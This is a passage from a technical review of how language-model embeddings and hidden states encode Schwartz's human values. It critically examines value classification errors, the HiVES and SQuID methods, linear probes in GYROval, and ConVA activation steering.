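The remaining 20 models named the correct value 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among their three choices 89.2% of the time. Of their 6,153 errors, 50.9% were values adjacent to the correct one. To estimate how many would be adjacent by chance, the researchers reshuffled each model's wrong answers while keeping its tendency to give certain labels. Of the reshuffled errors, 24.4% were adjacent. Values on the opposite side of the circle accounted for 6.4% of the real errors and 10.8% of the reshuffled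 ones.

Adjacent errors were also less serious in that the correct value was the model's second or third choice in 87.5% of them, compared with 47.2% of the other errors. The models had often identified roughly the right motive but ranked a similar value above the correct one.

Exact-match accuracy counts all these errors equally. If an adjacent value counted as correct, average accuracy would rise from 68% to about 84% (and chance level from 10% to 30%). ValueEval's scoring is stricter still, because predicting benevolence instead of universalism adds a false positive for benevolence and a false negative for universalism, which lowers both F1 scores. A macro F1 of 0.33 may therefore come from a classifier that mostly makes near misses or from one that is often badly wrong.

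Mistaking a value for its neighbour can still distort results, because many of the confusions run mainly in one direction. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of the universalism texts, but made the reverse error in only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. Neighbouring values can also belong to different higher-order groups, and 55.5% of all errors crossed a group boundary. Over the whole dataset, the predictions overstated Openness to Change by 4.9 percentage points and understated Conservation by 3.0. A researcher who used these predictions to describe a newspaper or a group of users would get a biased profile.

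The models' errors also differed greatly. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B misclassified 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B tended to misclassify hedonism as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B tended to do the reverse.

People find these distinctions difficult too. Two annotators independently chose a value for each text, using definitions and examples, and agreed on 62.4% of the texts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58. With this much disagreement, treating one label per text as correct is partly a convention, and an accuracy close to 100% would be suspicious.

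Chetvergov and colleagues tested models that generate answers, not probes on embeddings. Probes would probably confuse the same neighbouring values, because texts about benevolence and universalism share much of their vocabulary. A probe's confusion matrix would show whether it confuses them.

### How HiVES learns value categories

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon et al., 2026) introduces HiVES, an embedding trained on value categories. HiVES is the closest counterpart to UniVaR. Both use contrastive training, but HiVES groups texts by the value they express, while UniVaR groups answers by their source.

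The training texts came from six existing datasets with about 120,000 distinct texts in total. The datasets include ValueEval's arguments, ValuePrism, and ValueNet, a collection of short everyday scenarios. The labels came from four theories: Schwartz's values; Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to a few intuitive concerns such as care and fairness; seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross; and a classification of human rights. Three of the four theories have two or three levels. In Schwartz's, for example, self-transcendence contains benevolence, which contains caring and dependability.

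A panel of seven language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, assigned the labels level by level:

1. Each model picks a category at the current level.
2. If at least five models agree, or the leading category is at least two votes ahead, the panel accepts it and moves down a level.
3. Otherwise the models vote again, with "neutral" as an extra option. If most choose it, the text gets no further labels.
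4. Human annotators decide the cases that remain.

The two-vote rule allows a category to win without a majority of the panel. For example, three votes are enough if four other categories get one vote each. The models also voted on whether a text supports or opposes the value. The median vote decided the direction, and the researchers excluded texts whose direction remained unclear.

The first stage of training uses a hierarchical contrastive loss. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of texts $i$ and $j$ divided by a temperature. The matches for text $i$ at level $v$ are the other texts in the batch that share its labels down to that level as well as its direction. If $\bar{s}_v(i)$ is the average of $s_{ij}$ over these matches, text $i$ contributes

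$$\ell_v(i) = \log\Big(\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}}\Big) - \bar{s}_v(i)$$

to the loss, where the sum covers all other texts in the batch. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all texts and levels.

One ValueNet text, about a boy called Myles who wants to impress his parents in a baseball game, is labelled as supporting achievement. At the top level, the loss pulls this text towards every text that supports a self-enhancement value, including power. One level down, it pulls the text only towards others that support achievement. Two texts that support achievement are therefore pulled together at both levels, and end up closer than two that share only the top level. The loss never treats a text that opposes achievement as a match for this one.

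This loss places texts relative to others from the same theory but does not connect the theories. The second stage connects them with 274 anchors, which are short descriptions of situations, such as "Take money from the rich and give it to the poor." To create the anchors, the researchers embedded all the texts with a larger general-purpose model and divided them into about 500 clusters. GPT-4.1 summarised typical members of each cluster in one sentence, and the researchers removed weak clusters and near-duplicates. Training then pulls each text towards its own anchor and pushes it away from the others. Another set of anchors represents the categories of the individual theories.

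### What the HiVES evaluation measures

Kim and colleagues compared HiVES with UniVaR and with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the general-purpose encoder they started from, but not with BERT, RoBERTa or LaBSE. The labels are value categories and directions, and the measures use similarities between embeddings, not a probe. The researchers report gains of over 20% and over 50%, but give exact scores only in a chart. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores, because a correlation that rises from 0.2 to 0.3 grows by 50%, as does one that rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

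The first measure is hierarchical ranking accuracy. For a given text, the researchers draw up to five others, which should be progressively less similar to it:

1. a text with the same labels at every level and the same direction
2. a text with the same labels but the opposite direction
3. a text that shares the first two levels
4. a text that shares only the top level
5. a text with a different top-level label

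These form ten pairs, and the score is the share of pairs that the embedding puts in the right order. Random similarities would score 50%.

Whether a text supports or opposes a value has almost no influence on this score. An embedding that captured the taxonomy perfectly but did not distinguish support from opposition would order the first two texts correctly half the time and get the other nine pairs right, for an expected score of 95%. The measure also conflicts with the training loss, which treats a text that opposes the value as no better a match than an unrelated text. High ranking accuracy is therefore evidence that an embedding captures value topics, but very weak evidence that it captures stances.

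The second measure is the correlation between the similarity of two texts and a weighted count of the labels they share. Each shared level adds 1 to the count and a shared direction adds 0.5, so this measure also depends mostly on topic.

The third does depend on direction. For each value, the researchers subtract the average embedding of opposing texts from that of supporting texts, then check whether the resulting vectors for different values are nearly perpendicular. They treat this as a sign that the embedding separates the values cleanly, but random vectors in a space with about a thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular and would score around 0.97 out of 1. Schwartz's theory also predicts that some values are related, so perfect separation would be a fault. HiVES keeps some of these relations. For example, its vectors are fairly similar for benevolence and universalism, two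 values that Chetvergov and colleagues' models often confused.

UniVaR's weaker results in this comparison are not surprising, because it was trained to ignore subject matter, while HiVES's measures give higher scores to embeddings that group texts by subject, at least when the subject is a value. UniVaR could score poorly on these measures and still be good at what its researchers designed it for.

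The comparison with Qwen3-Embedding is more informative, but neither the main text nor the appendix on HiVES mentions a held-out set for these measures. The first stage of training alone ran for 450,000 steps with 64 texts each, enough to cover every text about 240 times. If the evaluation included training texts, part of the gain could come from memorising their labels.

Kim and colleagues report one result that does not depend on the panel's labels. They built value profiles of demographic groups from survey answers, partly using HiVES distances, and added them to the prompts of three language models. Profiles based on Schwartz's values raised the models' average accuracy in predicting each group's most common answers by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is modest evidence that the profiles are useful, but they also rely on separate scores for how strongly each answer expresses a value,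 so the embedding may have contributed little to the improvement.

### Topic words that give the category away

An encoder can score well on texts whose wording hints at the label just by representing words and their associations. For example, a classifier could probably label "We need to do more to protect the environment" correctly from the word "environment" alone. One of Chetvergov and colleagues' Russian texts says, roughly, that people should study and gain knowledge on their own. The expected label is self-direction, and the Russian word for "on their own" (*samostoyatelno*) is close in meaning to that label.

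The selection of texts can make this easier. Chetvergov and colleagues had two language models label 43,165 candidates and kept the third on which both agreed. For each value, they then took the 100 highest-scoring texts, limiting how many came from any one source. They acknowledge that this favours clear examples. Such examples are likely to contain more telltale words than ordinary text, so the same models might do worse on a random sample of what people write.

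The researchers examined 62 texts that at least ten models had misclassified in the same way. Most of the errors involved a change of meaning, such as classifying a demand for universal rights as kindness towards individuals, rather than a reaction to an isolated word. This is evidence about the errors, but it does not show how the models reached their correct answers.

Yeste and Rosso's experiments don't show how much of the 0.33 comes from vocabulary either. They gave DeBERTa extra features from a dictionary of words associated with Schwartz's values, and its score barely changed, probably because DeBERTa already recognises these words. Testing a classifier that used only the dictionary, or only word counts, would show how much vocabulary contributes.

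In HiVES, word overlap may have shaped the training targets, because the anchors come from clusters in a general-purpose embedding. One cluster, which GPT-4.1 summarised as "Sacrificing someone to save others", contains "Sacrificing my life to save children from a burning church" and "Sacrificing teammates to win the game". Both texts use the word "sacrificing", but the first is about giving up one's own life for others and the second is about giving up other people to win. Training HiVES to place both near the same anchor teaches it to group texts by that word rather than by value.

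Some texts are harder. ValuePrism's "Stealing bread to save a starving child" is labelled compassion but doesn't contain the word, and "stealing" might suggest a different value. Texts like this are a better test of whether an embedding captures more than vocabulary.

### Labels made by language models

When language models choose the labels, accuracy measures agreement with those models, which often disagree with one another and with people. Kim and colleagues asked several models to rate how strongly a text supports or opposes a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. The models disagreed about the sign for 48% of the items. Having them rank texts against each other instead reduced this to 29%. Rankings also matched the direction in ValueNet's human labels 86.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ratings.

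Chetvergov and colleagues' data allow a more direct comparison between models and people, because two language models chose the labels and human annotators checked them. At least one of the two annotators agreed with the label for 95.0% of the texts, and both agreed for 61.1%. Individual human judgements matched the labels 78.1% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched them 85.9% of the time, although the annotators had definitions of the values and it had only their names. Gemma may apply Schwartz's categories more consistently than the annotators did, or it may classify texts in a similar way to the models that chose the labels.

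The 20 models scored 68.3% on all 1,000 texts and 69.1% on the 950 whose label at least one annotator supported. These published averages imply that on the other 50 texts, where both annotators had rejected the label, the models chose it about 53% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Either the annotators were wrong about many of these texts, or language models share a reading of them that people do not. Fifty texts are few, but they illustrate how an embedding could score well by reproducing the judgements of language models.

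The effect on this study's main findings seems small. On the 611 texts whose labels both annotators confirmed, average accuracy was 70.6%, slightly higher than on the full set, and the main patterns of confusion remained.

HiVES has no comparable check on its category labels. Human annotators decided only the cases that the panel of seven models could not resolve, and they saw how the models had voted and were instructed to use the votes as evidence. The paper's human evaluation, with 25 participants, covered a separate database of scores for how strongly texts express each value. HiVES was trained on the panel's labels and then evaluated on how well it reproduced them. The other two embeddings had no such training.

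The sentences from ValueEval's 2024 competition would make a good independent test because human annotators labelled them and HiVES's training data seem to include only the earlier arguments. A linear probe on frozen HiVES, Qwen3, LaBSE and BERT embeddings, scored by macro F1 on the 19 values, would show how much of HiVES's advantage remains on human-labelled text. It would also provide the frozen-embedding baseline that Yeste and Rosso's comparisons lack.

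## Questionnaire items and Schwartz's value structure: the SQuID study

Schwartz's theory also predicts how values relate to one another, and researchers can check an embedding against that prediction without training a classifier. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) did this with the 57 items of PVQ-RR, the questionnaire behind one of the four UniVaR corpora. They labelled each item with its value from the questionnaire's scoring key, which assigns three items to each of the 19 values. They did not use source labels, because psychologists wrote all the items.

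### Compatible neighbours and conflicting opposites

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) compare the circle of values to a colour circle, in which each colour blends into the next. One action can serve two neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation. Pursuing values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, usually requires different actions. The theory specifies the order of the values around the circle but not the distances between them.

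If stimulation and security conflict, survey respondents who give one a high priority should tend to give the other a low one. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, computed the correlations among the four higher-order groups of values in 376 samples. The two pairs of groups that lie opposite each other correlated negatively in every sample. The correlations ranged from −0.45 to −0.86 for Openness to Change and Conservation, and from −0.26 to −0.76 for Self-Transcendence and Self-Enhancement.

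The theory requires only that correlations fall as values get further apart, so neighbouring values can correlate negatively. Openness to Change and Self-Transcendence are neighbours, and their correlation was negative in nearly every sample.

The signs of the correlations also depend on how researchers prepare the ratings. Most people consider most values important, and some rate everything highly. Rudnev and colleagues therefore centred the ratings by subtracting each person's average from all of that person's ratings. Without centring, almost all correlations were positive, even between opposing values, although their rank order was similar.

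### Why raw similarities are nearly all positive

The embeddings of any two questionnaire items have positive similarity, even if the items express conflicting values. The items follow one pattern, as in "It is important to her to care for nature", an example from *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, and an encoder represents this shared wording along with the value. Many encoders also place all texts in a narrow cone, which makes any two embeddings more similar.

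Pellert and colleagues review earlier ways around this problem. Hommel and Arslan relabelled sentence pairs so that contradictions counted as negative similarity, then fine-tuned an encoder on them. Wulff and Mata ignored the sign of the correlations. The first approach requires further training, and the second cannot distinguish compatible values from conflicting ones.

### The SQuID correction, step by step

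Pellert and colleagues propose an alternative, SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials). It works on any encoder's output and requires only a subtraction. The full analysis has five steps.

1. The researchers embedded the male and female versions of each item and averaged the two vectors.
2. They averaged all 57 item vectors and subtracted the result from each one.
3. They averaged the three corrected vectors for each value, which left 19 vectors.
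4. They computed the Pearson correlation between every two of these, 171 pairs in all.
5. They converted the correlations into dissimilarities and applied multidimensional scaling, a method that draws similar things close together on a map.

Step 2 is SQuID itself. If $y_i$ is the embedding of item $i$, the corrected vector is

$$a_i = y_i - \frac{1}{57}\sum_{j=1}^{57} y_j$$

Suppose a questionnaire has only four items, for values at quarter turns around the circle, and an encoder with four coordinates.

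| Item | Raw vector | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | (5, 3, −4, −4) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Power | (4, 4, −3, −5) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| Security | (3, 5, −4, −4) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Benevolence | (4, 4, −5, −3) | (0, 0, −1, 1) |

The average of the raw vectors is (4, 4, −4, −4), which represents what all four items share. Before this average is subtracted from each vector, stimulation correlates at 0.97 with its neighbours, power and benevolence, and at 0.94 with its opposite, security. Afterwards, it correlates at 0 with its neighbours and −1 with security.

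SQuID subtracts the average item from each embedding, which is the same operation as centring human ratings, a familiar correction in survey research. A survey item has one rating from each respondent, and an item's embedding has one number for each coordinate. Subtracting the average item removes each coordinate's mean over the 57 items, just as centring removes each respondent's mean. The lack of negative correlations is therefore not unique to language models.

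Some negative correlations are certain to appear after the subtraction, whatever the sentences are about. The corrected vectors add up to zero, which implies

$$\sum_{i<j} a_i \cdot a_j = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is negative unless all the items have identical embeddings. The same is true after subtracting each vector's own mean, as Pearson's formula does. Fifty-seven sentences on a topic unrelated to values would also produce some negative correlations, so the evidence about values lies in which pairs are negative.

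### Five encoders and 53,472 people

Pellert and colleagues chose five encoders, none of which were in the UniVaR test. At the time, Linq-Embed-Mistral, with 7.11 billion parameters, was the best open model on the sentence-similarity tasks in MTEB, a large embedding benchmark, and a Google Gemini model was the best closed one. Jina v3 and KaLM are smaller general-purpose encoders with about half a billion parameters each. Wulff and Mata fine-tuned the fifth, mpnet-personality, on 200,000 pairs of questionnaire items and the correlations between people's answers to them.

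The human data come from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions of the questionnaire. Their analysis reproduced the predicted order of the 19 values exactly. Pellert and colleagues used the average results across the groups as their reference, which leaves out the variation between groups. In Rudnev and colleagues' samples, for example, the correlation between Conservation and Self-Transcendence ranged from −0.45 to 0.55.

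The table gives the main results for embeddings after the correction. Cronbach's alpha measures how well the three items for each value agree with one another. The last two columns compare each encoder's map with the human map, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Mean alpha | Match on first axis | Match on second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
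| Jina v3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Human ratings | 0.70 | – | – |
| Random vectors | −0.05 | – | – |

### Internal consistency

If three items have equal variance and an average correlation of $r$, alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{3r}{1+2r}$$

Linq's mean alpha of 0.77 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.53 between items for the same value, compared with 0.44 for the human mean of 0.70. Linq's alpha is higher than the human alpha for 15 of the 19 values.

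Values with higher alphas in one kind of data also tend to have higher alphas in the other. Humility has the lowest alpha both with Linq (0.46) and with people (0.47), and concern for nature has the highest (0.92 and 0.83). Across all 19 values, the two sets of published alphas correlate at about 0.81, or 0.70 without humility.

### Correlations between values and the map

For Linq, the 171 correlations between values agree fairly well with the human ones. The two sets correlate at 0.74, so a linear fit explains 55% of the variance. The published confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.80, is what the standard formula gives for 171 independent pairs. But these pairs overlap because they come from only 19 values, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

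Linq's map is roughly circular. The three kinds of universalism lie close together, and the two kinds of power are roughly opposite them. Self-direction lies far from conformity. The map differs from the human one in some ways, such as placing stimulation closer to hedonism.

A map made by multidimensional scaling has no fixed orientation, so the researchers rotated Linq's map to fit the human one as closely as possible before comparing them. The two axes scored 0.88 and 0.82, much higher than random vectors did. By a common convention, 0.85 to 0.94 counts as fair similarity, so the second axis falls just short.

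The phrase "on par with human data" in the paper's title is fair for internal consistency, at least with the best encoder. It is harder to justify for the map, because Pellert and colleagues do not compare Linq's score with a human benchmark. Schwartz and Cieciuch's coefficients could provide one, since they rotated each cultural group's map to fit the pooled one and computed similar coefficients. If typical groups score around 0.85, Linq is about as close to the average as a group of people is, but if they score 0.98, it is clearly worse.

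The result also depends heavily on the encoder. Gemini does reasonably well, but Jina matches the human map on only one axis. mpnet-personality matches it on neither, even though it is the only one of the five encoders trained on people's answers to questionnaires. Those questionnaires were about personality rather than values.

### What the correction contributes

Pellert and colleagues report very little about the uncorrected embeddings. For PVQ-RR, they show a heat map of the similarities between items before and after the subtraction, and negative correlations are visible only after it. They don't report alpha, the match between maps, or the correlation that was 0.74 after the subtraction for the uncorrected embeddings.

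Removing what all the items share makes alpha a stricter test. Without this step, alpha would almost certainly be higher but less informative. In the four-item example, the stimulation, power and security items have an average raw correlation of 0.96, so their alpha would be 0.99 even though they belong to three different values.

The effect on the map is harder to predict. The researchers used ordinal multidimensional scaling, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. In the example, the subtraction doesn't change that order, because neighbours are more similar than opposites with or without it, so the map would be the same. Rudnev and colleagues make the related point that, in human data, a large distance on such a map need not mean a negative correlation.

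The order can change if some items are much closer to the average than others. Two further items, (4.5, 3.5, −4, −4) and (3.5, 4.5, −4, −4), have a raw correlation of 0.98, higher than that between neighbouring values in the example, but after the subtraction their correlation is −1. A map of the raw embeddings would help to show whether such cases are common in PVQ-RR.

For three personality questionnaires, Pellert and colleagues compare results before and after the correction, but only by the range between the lowest and highest correlation. On one of them, the International Personality Item Pool, the range rose from 0.14 to 1.19 for KaLM, from 0.23 to 0.92 for Linq and from 0.82 to 1.00 for mpnet-personality. They take the wider ranges as a sign that SQuID captures opposition between items. This is weak evidence, because subtracting a large shared component usually widens the range even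 if the negative correlations fall on the wrong pairs.

Personality questionnaires could provide a harder test, because they often include reversed items. For example, "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless" measure the same trait in opposite directions. PVQ-RR describes people by what they consider important, so its negative correlations reflect conflicts between different values and do not show whether an embedding distinguishes endorsing a value from rejecting it.

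### Similar wording within a scale

Psychologists write the items for each value to measure one narrow idea, so they tend to reuse words. SQuID removes the wording common to all 57 items but not the words shared only by the three items for a single value. If all three items about nature contain "nature" or "environment", almost any encoder will place them close together, and alpha will be high. Humility, which Schwartz and Cieciuch define as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, has no such obvious keyword.

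This remains possible even though the same values have high and low alphas in people's answers. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, alpha was also lowest for humility (0.59) and highest for nature (0.87). This could be because caring for nature is a more unified idea than humility, or because people give similar answers to similarly worded sentences, in which case wording would raise both sets of alphas.

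Shared wording within a scale explains the map less convincingly, because the map depends on relations between scales. Jina and KaLM have mean alphas close to the human one, but their maps match the human map much less closely than Linq's does. An encoder can evidently group the items for each value without arranging the values as people do.

Some of the 19 values, such as the two kinds of power, are subdivisions of one broader value, and their items may also share vocabulary. But only 8 of the 171 pairs of values belong to the same broader value, so these pairs are unlikely to account for most of the agreement with human data.

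Pellert and colleagues do not test how much wording contributes to their results. Their only baseline is random vectors, which contain no information about the text. A better baseline would be vectors that count the words in each item. If word counts produced an alpha near 0.7 but no circle, the circle in the encoder's map would be the more impressive finding. If they also produced the circle, wording alone could explain most of both results.

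### The questionnaire in the training data

PVQ-RR is freely available online, and Schwartz's theory has a large literature. If an encoder's training text included the scoring key, the encoder might place a value's three items close together because the key lists them together. It could similarly have learned which values conflict from articles about Schwartz's circle.

Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but do not consider it crucial. They argue that they gave the encoders no hint of the study's aim, using either the questionnaire's standard instructions or no prompt. They also point to Linq's moderate size and good performance on many other tasks.

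These arguments are not very strong. Associations learned in training can affect an embedding without a hint in the prompt, and a model with seven billion parameters could easily store facts about 57 short sentences. Linq's good general performance makes it plausible that it could place unfamiliar items correctly, but does not show that it did so here. The researchers do not test whether Linq saw the items in training, and the three personality questionnaires cannot rule this out because they are well known too. Items that nobody had published before the encoder's training would be a direct test.

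### How this differs from a probe's accuracy

A linear probe could assign every text to the right one of 19 values even if the embedding placed benevolence next to power and far from universalism, because accuracy does not depend on how the values relate to each other. Pellert and colleagues' analysis directly tests how the embedding arranges the values. It fits no weights to the labels, so its agreement with human data cannot come from a classifier that learned the labels.

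A probe's accuracy on held-out texts measures how well a rule learned from some texts works on others, which SQuID does not test. Pellert and colleagues averaged the three items for each value and compared the averages, so their result does not show how reliably anyone could identify the value in a new sentence, let alone in a long chatbot answer that touches on several values. PVQ-RR alone would hardly be enough for such a test, because holding out one item per value would leave the probe only two per value to learn from.

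An embedding can contain value information even if it matches the human map poorly. A linear probe might recover the 19 categories from Jina's or mpnet-personality's embeddings, as one recovered source labels from BERT's embeddings when nearest-neighbour classification mostly failed.

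## Linear probes on the hidden states of generative models

The encoders in the experiments so far produce one vector per text. A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, generates text one token at a time. Like BERT, it updates each token's vector at every layer, and researchers can train probes on these internal vectors, called hidden states.

In most current models, each layer adds its result to a running vector:

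$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f_l(h^{(l)})$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is a token's vector at layer $l$, and $f_l$ is the layer's computation, which also uses earlier tokens. Much of the vector carries over from one layer to the next, so neighbouring layers contain similar information. The choice of layer still affects a probe's result, and a 36-layer model has 36 options.

Researchers can use a linear probe's weights, which define a direction $v$, to steer a generative model. While the model is running, they replace the hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and let the remaining layers continue. An encoder's finished embedding does not allow this experiment because no layers remain to process the change. If the output changes as expected, the direction affects the output as well as correlating with the label. A probe alone cannot establish this, because a model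 may contain information that it never uses.

### Sixty scenarios for each cultural axis

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) gives language models short scenarios with two acceptable courses of action. The options contrast obedience with emancipation (autonomy, choice, equality and voice) on one axis, and a sacred outlook with a secular one on the other. Both axes come from the research behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. The main study compares the choices of 20 models on 224 scenarios. A smaller study trains linear probes on four open models: Gemma-2-9b-it from Google, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, and a-vibe and T-lite from two Russian companies.

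The labels appear to be the model's own choices, such as the emancipative option over the obedient one. They are not source labels or value categories. The researchers write that the probes recover the "axis label", but each probe used scenarios from only one axis, and the majority baselines roughly follow how often each model chose one side.

For each axis, the researchers used 60 scenarios, most of which had divided the models. They scored the probes by fivefold cross-validation, training on 48 scenarios and testing on the other 12, five times, so that each scenario was tested once. They did this for every layer and reported the best layer's score.

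| Model | Axis | Best layer | Accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Correct out of 60, probe / baseline | Gain / largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Obedient–emancipative | 40 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 58 / 54 | 4 / 6 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Sacred–secular | 37 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 56 / 38 | 18 / 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Obedient–emancipative | 3 | 68.3 | 51.7 | 41 / 31 | 10 / 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | Sacred–secular | 27 | 71.7 | 55.0 | 43 / 33 | 10 / 27 |
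| a-vibe | Obedient–emancipative | 32 | 78.3 | 55.0 | 47 / 33 | 14 / 27 |
| a-vibe | Sacred–secular | 33 | 71.7 | 51.7 | 43 / 31 | 12 / 29 |
| T-lite | Obedient–emancipative | 22 | 95.0 | 63.3 | 57 / 38 | 19 / 22 |
| T-lite | Sacred–secular | 29 | 93.3 | 53.3 | 56 / 32 | 24 / 28 |

The highest accuracy in the table is also the smallest improvement over always predicting the most common choice. Gemma made the same choice in 54 of the 60 obedient–emancipative scenarios, so always predicting that choice is 90.0% accurate, and the probe gets only four more scenarios right. That lead is too small to be confident that the probe would do better on new scenarios. Even in the best case for the probe, where the two methods differ only on those four scenarios, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of about 6%.

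Gemma's hidden states contain more information about the choice than the probe's margin over the baseline suggests. The probe made only two errors, so it identified at least four of the six scenarios in which Gemma made its rarer choice, whereas a constant answer identifies none. The chance that four scenarios picked at random would all be among those six is about 1 in 32,500. Balanced accuracy would show this better than the margin does. It is between 83% and 98%, depending on where the two errors fall, compared with 50% for a constant answer.

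### Sampling error and the choice of layer

Qwen3-8B's result on the same axis has the opposite problem. The baseline is low and the gain is ten scenarios, but the accuracy itself is uncertain. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.683 \times 0.317}{60}} \approx 0.060$$

or about 6 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 57% to 80%. The baseline of 51.7% lies outside it, so the probe would seem to have found something if the researchers had fixed the layer in advance.

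Instead, they chose the layer with the highest cross-validated accuracy and reported that accuracy. Each layer's score is partly luck, and picking the maximum favours layers that were lucky. Suppose the hidden states contained no information, every probe guessed at random, and the scores of Qwen3's 36 layers were independent. A single layer would average 50%, but the best of 36 would average about 64%. The chance of 41 or more correct answers is 0.3% for one layer, and the chance that at least one of 36 layers gets there is

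$$1 - (1 - 0.0031)^{36} \approx 11\%$$

This overstates the problem, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and their scores are correlated. If the 36 layers were equivalent to about five independent ones, the best score would average between 57% and 58%. Either way, Qwen3's true accuracy is probably below 68.3%. Its peak at layer 3 also looks suspicious, because little of the computation needed to compare the two options has happened by then. Either chance or a cue in the wording would explain the peak.

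Nested cross-validation avoids the bias by choosing the layer using only the training scenarios in each round, then scoring that layer on the held-out scenarios. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this and for that reason report no significance tests, although their discussion still describes all eight results as "significantly" above the baseline. The correction would hardly matter for T-lite, or for Gemma on the sacred–secular axis, because random guessing would almost never reach 93% on 60 scenarios, even with many layers to choose from.

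### The chosen value or the chosen option

Even if the accuracy is reliable, it does not show what the probe detected, because a probe that detected only which option the model was about to name would also score very well. A word-based rule could identify the emancipative or secular option in 141 scenarios, and it was Option 2 in 129 of them. The average rates at which the 20 models chose the emancipative or secular side also differ by less than one percentage point from the rates at which they chose Option 2.

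If the vectors come from the end of the prompt, the probes may simply predict the letter that the model is about to output. Gemma's best probes are at layers 37 and 40 of 42, which makes this more plausible. The last layers prepare the next token, and in this test the next token is the answer.

Presenting each scenario in both orders would distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers mention a pilot that found no substantial effect of order, but they kept no record of its size. They plan to repeat part of the benchmark with the order reversed. They also selected 40 control scenarios on which the models agreed but never extracted hidden states for them, so they could not test whether the directions are specific to contested value choices.

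### Value vectors from matched pairs

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, took more care over other differences that might separate the two classes. Their method, ConVA, looks for one direction for each of Schwartz's ten original values. Each label includes a stance as well as a value category, because the classifier for security, for example, must separate texts that support security from texts that oppose it.

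When the researchers asked GPT-4o for supporting and opposing texts, the supporting texts about security often mentioned digital and financial matters, while the opposing texts rarely did. A classifier could have learned to detect these topics instead of the attitude towards security. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write 100 supporting texts for each value and then rewrite each one to express the opposite attitude, keeping the same situation and, as far as possible, the same sentence structure. The two classes then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, up from 3.

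For each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a text with hidden state $e$ supports the value:

$$P(e) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot e + b)}}, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

(The $e$ with an exponent is Euler's number.) The value vector $v$ has length 1 and points in the direction in which this probability rises fastest.

Matching removes most of the difference in topic, which is an improvement on datasets where a value's name or typical subjects reveal it. Some differences in vocabulary remain. "Safe" and "secure" were frequent only in the texts that support security, and "freely" and "unpredictability" only in those that oppose it. The researchers also identified the tokens that each vector would make more likely. The vector for hedonism gave "indulge" and "treats", but most of the top tokens for power were fragments with no clear connection to it.

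### Opposed values that point the same way

Jin and colleagues then compared the ten vectors by cosine similarity at layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat. Values from the same higher-order group in Schwartz's theory tended to have similar vectors, as did the five values he associates with growth and self-expansion. However, security and self-direction also had similar vectors, although the theory puts them in opposing groups. The researchers conclude that language models have some understanding of how values relate but do not reproduce the human value system.

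The comparison relies on a heat map, without a statistical test of the match. The similarity between opposed values may simply reflect the prompts, which asked for supporting texts that show the value's importance and bring the story to a satisfying conclusion, and for opposing texts that express resistance. All ten classifiers may therefore have learned partly to separate affirmation from resistance, whatever the value, which would make their vectors more similar. Subtracting the average vector from each, as SQuID does with questionnaire items, would show whether security and self-direction still point the same way.

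### From reading a value to changing the output

To steer a model, Jin and colleagues add just enough of the value vector for the classifier's probability to reach a target $P_0$. Since $w \cdot v = \lVert w \rVert$, the required amount is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w \cdot e + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The target probability for security was 97.5%, or a classifier score of 3.66. If the current score is −2, a probability of 12%, the vector must raise it by 5.66. If the probability is already above the target, the method changes nothing. The researchers apply the method at every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate on test data, except the last five layers, because changes there made the output less fluent.

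The unmodified Llama-2 listed pros and cons when asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones. With the tradition vector, it described traditional holidays as a source of joy that people should honour. Three human raters judged 100 steered answers, ten for each value, and found that 79% to 87% favoured the intended value. The share was 30% to 43% when the model was instead instructed to act as someone with that value, and 47% to 52% with an earlier steering method. Steering worked about as well when the prompt told the model to act as someone who violates the value.

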